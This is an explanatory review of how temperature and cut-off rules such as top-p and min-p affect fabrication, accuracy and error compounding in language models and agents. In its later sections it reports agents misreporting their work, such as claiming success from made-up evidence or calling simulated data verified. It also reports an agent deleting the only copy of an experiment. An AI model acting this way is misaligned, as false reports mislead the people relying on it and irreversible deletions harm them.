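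The test method, called RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts and uses templates to turn it into documents. The correct answer to every question is therefore known in advance, and no human or AI judge has to score the responses. Some questions ask for a fact in a single document, which tests grounding. Others ask the model to combine facts from several documents, for instance by counting or adding them up. A third group asks about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out, and a specific answer to any of these counts as fabrication.

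At 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama 3.2 1B to 97% for GLM 4.5. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, and the median model fabricated on about a quarter of the questions that had no answer. Models that were good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated on about half of the unanswerable ones. Results were worse with longer documents, and at 200,000 tokens every model had a fabrication rate of at least 10%.

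Temperature affected accuracy much less than the choice of model did. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, compared with more than 70 between the best and worst models. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had a gap of 7.9 points. Accuracy could also vary more on questions that combined several documents, with gaps of up to 12 points.

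Part of the 2-point gap between the best and worst temperatures is noise, because four scores would differ somewhat by chance even if temperature had no effect. Roig also ran seven models at temperature 0 on two types of hardware, and each model's overall accuracy differed between the two by 0.58 points on average. Random variation of that size would alone produce a gap of about 1 point between the best and worst of four temperatures.

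### Does temperature 0 increase fabrication?

Roig also counted which temperature came out best in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Combining documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Grounding | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Lowest fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

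The counts in the last row don't support the conclusion Roig draws from them, that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models and that setting the temperature to 0 can therefore increase hallucination. They compare temperature 0 with the best of three other temperatures. If temperature had no effect and all four scores were equally noisy, each temperature would score best about 25% of the time, so temperature 0 would win about 22 of the 90 comparisons. It won 42.

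The results also don't show that temperature 0 reduces fabrication. It is at one end of the range, and the ends are more often the best settings when models respond differently to temperature. Suppose raising the temperature steadily increased fabrication in half of the models and steadily reduced it by the same amount in the other half. Temperature 0 would then be best in 50% of cases but have no advantage on average.

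Temperature 0 may also have the best score more often because its scores are noisier, and a noisier score is more likely to be the best or the worst of the four. Greedy decoding gives much the same answers in all eight runs, so luck on individual questions does not average out as it does with sampling. The 90 combinations are also not independent, since they include the same models several times.

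A win rate of 47% is therefore compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no average effect. The 60% for overall accuracy is better evidence for temperature 0, because neither of these explanations would easily push the rate above 50%. Average fabrication rates at each temperature would be more informative than a count of wins. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43% at 32,000 tokens on Nvidia hardware.

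### Temperature 0 can produce endless answers

Roig found a much larger effect on responses that never finished. The study counted any response that reached the maximum length as a runaway, assuming the model had fallen into a loop. Runaways were rare in most models at 32,000 tokens but more common with longer documents, and most frequent at temperature 0.

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
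|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

For GLM 4.7, runaway responses were 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at 1.0. In eight of the ten cases that Roig lists, the rate fell with every increase in temperature. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, so the model keeps repeating a pattern for as long as another repetition is the most likely continuation.

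La Rosa's models also reached the length limit, but at high temperatures and with incoherent text. A response can therefore reach the limit because the temperature is too low or too high, and someone has to read it to find out which.

These failures matter even when average accuracy looks good. Roig calculates that a runaway rate of 0.29%, which GLM 4.7 had at temperature 0 with 128,000 tokens, would cause about 640 failed queries a month for 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. That seems reasonable for long documents and for models prone to looping, but the fabrication results add little support for it.

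### Newer tests also find small effects

RIKER tests whether models can read documents. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models remember, using 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A complete answer had to include both versions and nothing false.

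One study ran four open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, at temperatures of 0 and 1 with all other settings unchanged. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points, and no change was significant. Unlike Renze and Guven, the study used a test that compares each question's results at the two temperatures. At temperature 0, false or missing answers were 0.4 to 1.4 points less common for three of the models and 0.9 points more common for the fourth. *MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo-3-7B, whose accuracy on questions about real facts was 69.67% at temperature 0 and 69.42% at 0.5.

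Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, found one clear exception. They gave four older models with 7 billion parameters medical questions and relevant background text, at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by breaking it into simple factual statements and measuring how closely these matched the statements in a reference answer. Scores for Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral mostly stayed within 0.02. But on one of the two question sets, the score for Falcon-7B, the weakest of the four, fell from 0.604 at temperature 0 to 0.466 at 1.0. Falcon's responses clearly got worse, although the score measures similarity, so the drop is not equivalent to a 14-point fall in correct answers.

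There is less evidence on closed models. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) reports results for a system that rewrites personal documents with GPT-4.1-nano. Without safeguards, the system averaged 2.48 detected hallucinations per rewrite at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1.0. The standard deviations were larger than these averages, so the difference may well be chance. With all safeguards on, the average instead rose from 0.12 at temperature 0 to 0.24 at temperature 1.0.

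Tests of Google's Gemini 3 models provide some evidence about models that reason before answering, though the task involved no factual questions. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which has models write programs that build 3D objects, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash did about equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. All three models in the test did worst at 2.0.

### Exact answers are more sensitive

A low temperature should help most when the model usually ranks the right token first and a single wrong token ruins the answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and at each step the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right token and 0.01 to one wrong token. Sampling at T = 1 gets the whole answer right 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power). Sampling at T = 0.5 gets it right 99% of the time, and greedy decoding always does in this example.

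*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether Phi-4 can write nested expressions in a form that converts back to the original. Its accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. With two levels of nesting, accuracy stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature, but with five levels it fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. Most factual answers leave more room for variation than this task, because the model can word them in many ways and only a few tokens carry the facts.

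Some of what an agent writes must also be exactly right, such as an order number or a file path in a tool call. A low temperature can prevent an occasional error when the model's most likely token is correct, but even with greedy decoding, Phi-4 failed on nearly two-thirds of the expressions.

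## What do top-p and other cut-off rules add?

Cut-off rules such as top-p remove the least likely tokens before the sampler picks one. Each of these tokens is very unlikely to be picked, but their probabilities add up at every step, and without a cut-off, the chance of picking at least one grows with the length of the output.

Suppose that at each step 0.1% of the probability lies on tokens that would damage the output, such as a stray symbol in the middle of a command. The chance of avoiding all of them for 2,000 tokens is 0.999^2000, or about 14%, so the chance of sampling at least one is about 86%. For a 100-token answer, the chance of sampling at least one is only about 10%.

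A lower temperature also shrinks this tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 the right token has a probability of 99.9% and 10,000 bad tokens share the other 0.1% equally. At T = 0.7 the bad tokens' combined share falls to about one in a million, and the chance of picking at least one bad token in 2,000 falls from 86% to 0.2%. At T = 2 their share rises to 76%. A cut-off rule therefore removes far more probability at high temperatures than at low ones, where little of the tail is left.

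### The original case for nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p in 2019 to get readable long passages from GPT-2. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable complete text, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced incoherent text, which the researchers blamed on an "unreliable tail" of tokens that are individually unlikely but together receive too much probability from the model.

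"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" judged decoding rules partly by whether the generated text was about as predictable to the model as human writing. Text from beam search and from top-k with a small k was too predictable, while text sampled without a cut-off was not predictable enough. Nucleus (top-p) sampling came closest, and it also scored best on a measure that combined human ratings with statistics.

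None of these tests measured factual accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues also limited their argument to open-ended writing, such as stories. They noted that blandness and repetition are less of a problem in translation or summarization, where the input restricts the output. Filling in an order number in a tool call is much closer to translation than to writing a story, because the input restricts the output there too.

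Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later explained theoretically why cut-offs work. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a "nonzero true probability", meaning a nonzero probability in the distribution of real text that the model is trained to approximate. A wrong date can meet this condition because people write wrong dates.

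### An early attempt to make top-p more factual

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested whether top-p causes factual errors. They had base models continue a sentence, then counted the named entities, such as people, places and dates, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, had an error rate of 33% with top-p at 0.9 and 21% with greedy decoding. One token can make a sentence false, as when "1962" replaces "1961" as Barack Obama's birth year.

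Greedy decoding made the text repetitive, so they looked for a compromise. Their hypothesis was that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the start. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot yet be false, but few of the possible endings are true. Their rule, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore reduces p as the sentence goes on:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. The cut-off resets to p at the start of each sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onward.

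The table gives results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Diversity is the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding rule | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

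With a floor of 0.3, the rule reduced errors about four-fifths as much as greedy decoding did, but its output was more than a third less diverse than top-p's. Lowering p for the whole sentence produced more errors than the rule did at the same level of diversity.

The error measure is crude because it counts a true name as an error if the article omits it. Repetitive text also introduces fewer new names to get wrong. But the measure agreed fairly well with an expert's judgments (a correlation of −0.77), and its flaws are unlikely to account for a 12-point gap between top-p and greedy decoding. That gap is also far larger than the effects of temperature in recent tests of chat models. Lee and colleagues tested base models, and even in those models a change in training helped more than the choice of decoding rule, cutting entity errors from 42% to 24%.

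### Min-p and the dispute over it

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, a cut-off that drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 60%, the threshold is 6%. If the most likely token has a probability of 20%, the threshold is 2%, so more candidates remain when the model is less certain.

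In one example, the model has to complete a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 and 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", and "light" has only a 38% chance of being chosen. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which gives "light" an 81% chance.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. On GPQA, a science exam, min-p scored 26% and top-p scored 6% at a temperature of 2, but guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. Min-p probably kept the text coherent enough to contain an answer without making the answers any better.

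The paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) criticized it in detail in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They found that the original human study had left out the scores for sampling without a cut-off, which made up a third of the total. When they compared min-p with the two alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures, only 1 of the 12 differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

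Schaeffer and colleagues reran GSM8K on several model families at temperatures from 0 to 3, testing the same number of settings for each rule. Min-p's best score was about the same as the best score from the other rules. Nguyen and colleagues had claimed that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, but they withdrew the figure after Schaeffer and colleagues questioned it.

Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising their paper to add the missing scores. They defended comparing rules at fixed temperatures, because users typically pick one temperature and keep it. They also ran a second human study, which they say "reinforced our findings". In Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the same data, min-p came out ahead only in conditions where it scored lower than it did at a more moderate temperature.

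Much of this dispute is about whether to compare sampling methods at a high temperature or at the temperature where each is most accurate. When developers must use a high temperature, min-p limits the damage to the model's output, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the data weakly support this. The second comparison is the one that matters for factual work, and there is little evidence that min-p raises the best accuracy developers can reach when they are free to choose the temperature.

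La Rosa tested all the rules in one setup, and the results fit this interpretation. On the six models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no cut-off rule clearly improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, although the data were consistent with a gain of up to 9 points. At 1.3, every rule recovered some accuracy on models that had lost a lot of it.

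### Temperature and the cut-off interact

The second human study of min-p applied temperature before the cut-off instead of after it, and also changed the values of p, the participants, the stories and the scoring instructions. Nobody can tell which of these changes caused any difference from the first study.

The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p can alone decide the outcome. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99.9%, 10,000 bad tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally, T = 2, and top-p is 0.9. If the software applies temperature first, the right token falls to 24%, and top-p keeps about 8,700 bad tokens to reach 90%. The sampler then picks a bad token 73% of the time. If the software applies top-p first, only the right token passes the cut-off, so the sampler always picks it.

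Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that the Hugging Face library and the popular servers vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before the cut-off rules, while llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, applies it after them by default. They counted how many tokens each rule kept when ten models wrote long stories with temperature applied first.

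| Rule | Median tokens kept at T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Top-k 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-nσ applies its cut-off to the logits instead of the probabilities, and keeps only tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. Changing the temperature scales the standard deviation and the gaps between logits by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

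Roush and colleagues also tried choosing the candidate tokens at T = 1 and then applying the temperature. On long structured outputs at a temperature of 1.5, this raised the score with top-p at 0.95 from 1% to 25%. Most of the damage from high temperature therefore came from the extra tokens it let past the cut-off. The order matters much less at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa found that reversing it changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

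A developer who lowers the temperature and top-p together and then sees fewer errors cannot tell which change helped. If the new temperature is 0, the change to top-p had no effect, because every cut-off rule keeps the most likely token. Testing every combination of the two settings separates their effects. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested five temperatures with each of four top-p values and found that top-p had no consistent effect on how similar the generated stories were.

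Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss interactions between settings. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), which asked models to draw random values from a given distribution, varied temperature, top-p and top-k separately while keeping the other two at recommended values. When it varied temperature for the Qwen3 models, top-k stayed at 20, so even at a temperature of 10 they could sample each token from at most 20 candidates.

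### Coding agents with different cut-offs

Evidence on agents is thin and comes mainly from Roush and colleagues. They ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where an attempt succeeds if the agent's changes pass the project's tests. Three of the five researchers also worked on min-p, though another group's rule, top-nσ, held up best in their experiments. The table shows the share of 100 issues that agents using Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

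| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

(The higher scores for min-p and top-nσ at 1.5 may reflect the limit of 250 steps, which more agents ran into at T = 1. With 500 steps, their scores barely changed between the two temperatures.)

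The failures at high temperature were mostly garbled commands. Across three Qwen3.5 models at a temperature of 1.5, agents using top-p averaged 6.6 commands per run that the scaffold could not parse, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. Roush and colleagues also tested a version of top-nσ that always kept at least two tokens. At a temperature of 2, this change raised unparseable commands from 0.06 to 9.6 per run, because the agent could now pick a second token even where only one was right.

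Gemma-4-31B was an exception, resolving about half of the issues under every rule at a temperature of 1.5. Its probabilities stayed so concentrated that top-p still typically kept a single token when the model wrote stories.

Few people would run a coding agent at a temperature of 1.5, so the results at T = 1 are more useful. Roush and colleagues compared top-p at 0.9 with no cut-off in five sets of runs on three Qwen3.5 models, with 300 attempts per rule in total. The agents resolved 139 issues with top-p and 141 without it. On 62 attempts only one of the two methods succeeded, top-p on 30 and plain sampling on 32. If 0.1% of the probability at each step lay on damaging tokens, agents that write thousands of tokens per run should have done visibly worse without a cut-off. These models probably give such tokens much less probability, or the agents recover from most of the damage.

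A difference of a few points could still exist. When Roush and colleagues repeated one set of 50 issues at T = 1, top-p's score fell from 46% to 38% with no change in settings. All the agents used the same scaffold and open-weight models, and top-p was always set to 0.9. The tests counted resolved issues, which is weak evidence of whether an agent invents or misreports facts.

### Reading and copying from long documents

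Roush and colleagues' tests without agents are closer to factual work. In one, the model had to find each of 16 values hidden in novels of up to a million tokens. LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents. LongProc requires long, exact outputs, such as a table built from a web page. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Test and temperature | No cut-off | Top-p 0.9 | Top-nσ, n = 1 |
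|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden values, T = 0.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| Hidden values, T = 1 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| LongBench v2, T = 0.7 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| LongBench v2, T = 1 | 37.5 | 36.6 | 39.5 |
| LongProc, T = 0.7 | 28.6 | 31.1 | 29.8 |
| LongProc, T = 1 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 29.3 |

Top-p helped most clearly on LongProc, as the tail calculation predicts for long outputs in which small errors count. At T = 1, it added 6.4 points on LongProc but made little difference on the other two tests. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 without any cut-off added 5.9 points on LongProc, and adding top-p gained another 2.5.

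## How does one wrong statement spread through a multi-step task?

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = p^n

With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, this is about 37%. With p = 0.999 it is 90%. Solving for n gives the length of task that an agent can complete with a success rate of s:

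n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step independently succeeds with probability p, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that gains that look small on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

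By the same reasoning, a sampling setting that hardly matters for single answers could matter a lot for an agent. If a lower temperature cut the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.5%, most tests of single answers would be too noisy to show it, but success over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. Real tasks depart from the assumptions behind this calculation, and some of these departures reduce the benefit.

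### The error rate is not constant

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant failure rate fits data on research-engineering tasks fairly well if task length is the number of minutes a human would need. He gave up this hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted Gus Hamilton's finding that a failure rate that falls during the task fits better.

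Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data cannot support that conclusion either, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. The average risk per step starts at 5.5%. After 50 steps, nearly all the runs still going are on the easier tasks, so the average has dropped to 1.1%, although no task has become safer.

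Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a repeat, the gap was 14 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 13 at the model's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6.

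### Repairs matter as much as errors

Agents can also repair their errors. Let q be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. (An error that no later step depends on can count as repaired.) The formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − q(1 − r))^n

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
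|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Repairing half of all errors therefore helps exactly as much as making half as many.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the run was usually beyond recovery about one step later. The researchers judged this in hindsight, so "beyond recovery" means only that the agent did not recover.

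Agents recover from mistakes much more often in some kinds of task than in others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked where agents first went wrong in a collection of 2,518 runs. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering but only 19% of the time in computer use (here, tasks in a terminal). If those rates applied to each error separately, an agent that made errors on 1% of steps would complete 76% of 100-step tasks in software engineering and 44% in computer use.

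Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. Software agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but failing tests exposed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty, so feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### An early error makes later ones likelier

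In the same software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering would appear even if errors had no effect on later steps, because runs on hard tasks contain more errors throughout. Stronger evidence that one error leads to another comes from experiments that separate a model's knowledge from the text it has already written.

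*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studies how errors spread within a single answer. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then explained their answer. GPT-4, for instance, wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and justified this by writing that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor.

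Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false explanations when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these claims snowballed hallucinations. Once "No" was in the text, an explanation that fitted it became the likely continuation. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, since the model could answer the separate question correctly.

The models' accuracy on these questions, only 17% on average for GPT-4, is a poor guide to their accuracy in ordinary use. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned toward the other answer got most of the set wrong. This doesn't affect the main finding, which is about what the models wrote after a wrong answer.

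Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, but temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar error rates. They argued that top-k and top-p would not help either, because these rules only remove less likely words and so keep an opening word the model already favors. Asking the models to reason before answering helped much more, and eliminated the errors on one of the three sets of questions. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning usually contained a snowballed claim.

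### What a history of errors does to a model

Sinha and colleagues tested a similar effect over many turns. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total, then reply with only the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

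Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total don't explain the decline. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

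Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to predict likely text, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another. The trends in the main experiment were much the same at temperature 0, and voting over several samples at each turn helped only slightly.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect. They were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when every one was right, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Telling ordinary models to think step by step or to recheck their totals did not remove the effect. Deleting older turns from the prompt helped, but only because this task requires only the latest total.

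Keeping a running total is far simpler than most agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because an agent may repeat a failed action just because it can't find a better one.

Later work suggests that reasoning is only a partial remedy, because a model can identify an error and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put a wrong draft solution in the prompt and looked at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On the Game of 24 puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, still did much worse than it did without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they did without a draft.

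Tool calls show a similar pattern. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task and identified the tool calls that successful runs shared. After a call outside this shared path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

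### Why agents miss their errors

Many errors produce no visible sign for several steps. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had succeeded and built a whole website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a repository. Unverified assumptions caused 31% of the decisive errors in the failed runs, more than any other category.

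*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents that used six models, to measure how much a visible sign of a fault helps agents notice it. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 27% of trials that had no fault, so the 59% overstates how well they detect wrong values. A prompt asking for a check after each call did not close the gap. Reasoning versions of the models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions.

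An agent may also have the evidence it needs and not use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When something went wrong, agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

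The exact numbers are uncertain because an AI model labeled the runs and nobody measured its agreement with human annotators. A sample of failed runs also leaves out the cases where agents repaired their errors and succeeded. Zhao and colleagues included both successful and failed runs and found that agents responded to at least one sign of an error before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

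Fabrication can be a late result of such a chain. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. A false statement in an agent's final report may therefore stem from an ordinary mistake many steps earlier.

### Chance slips and firm false beliefs

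Decoding affects only some of the errors that start these chains. Sometimes the model's most likely token is right but the sampler picks a wrong one, which greedy decoding prevents. In other cases, the model gives nearly all the probability to a false answer, so it repeats that answer at any ordinary temperature. Many errors fall somewhere between these two cases.

The benefit of a lower temperature depends on how common chance slips are. If they account for half of a 1% per-step error rate, removing them all raises success over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. If they account for a tenth, success rises only to 40%. Labeling an existing run, as Wang and colleagues did, cannot show whether an error was a chance slip. Finding out would require rerunning the agent many times from the point just before the error.

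In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make a similar distinction for plain questions. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If newer models follow this pattern, sampling settings will affect a shrinking share of factual errors.

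A model can make a self-consistent error even when it is uncertain, because a temperature of 0.5 shifts probability toward the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% at T = 1 and a single alternative the other 10%. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is 83%.

Tan and colleagues also found that self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A different model may therefore catch errors that more samples from the same model would only repeat.

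An agent can also become confident in a chance error after writing it in its notes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a conversation. The models became more confident after seeing them, and their own errors often repeated the planted ones. Suppose a contract ends in May, but the sampler picks the unlikely token "March" when the agent writes its notes. Lowering the temperature for the final report would not help, because the notes in the prompt make "March" the most likely token.

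Rereading the contract would correct the error. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that going back to the sources about every nine steps was enough to control the buildup of distortion across tool calls. The right interval for another agent depends on how often it makes errors and how serious they are.

### Steps that cannot be undone

An error does more harm when the agent can't check or undo the step. A misspelled file name usually produces an error message, and a bad edit can be reversed, but a payment or a sent email often can't be. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they examined, 75% of them irreversible. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

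For steps that can be undone, a scaffold can save earlier states and let the agent return to them. *AgentRewind* (2026) did this and reports higher success rates on long tasks. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have run into it again. Restoring the agent's state also does not undo its outside actions, and the agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

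Rewinding to an earlier state is less useful with greedy decoding, because an agent given exactly the same prompt will probably repeat the error. Sampling, or adding a note to the prompt about what went wrong, gives it a chance to do something else.

Irreversible steps can cause many failures even when they are rare. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps and repairs 90% of its errors, except on five steps that cannot be undone. It completes the task 86% of the time, and those five steps cause about a third of the failures. A check that stops 90% of the errors on these steps before they take effect raises the success rate to 90%. Halving the error rate on the other 95 steps would help about as much.

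## Do agents succeed more often at lower temperatures?

Lowering the temperature should help an agent if many of its failures come from mistakes introduced by random sampling, but make little difference if most come from false claims the model rates as highly likely. It could also do harm, because an agent that always takes its most likely action has fewer ways out of a bad situation. In the largest direct test, Bjarnason and colleagues compared coding agents at two temperatures across 60,000 attempts.

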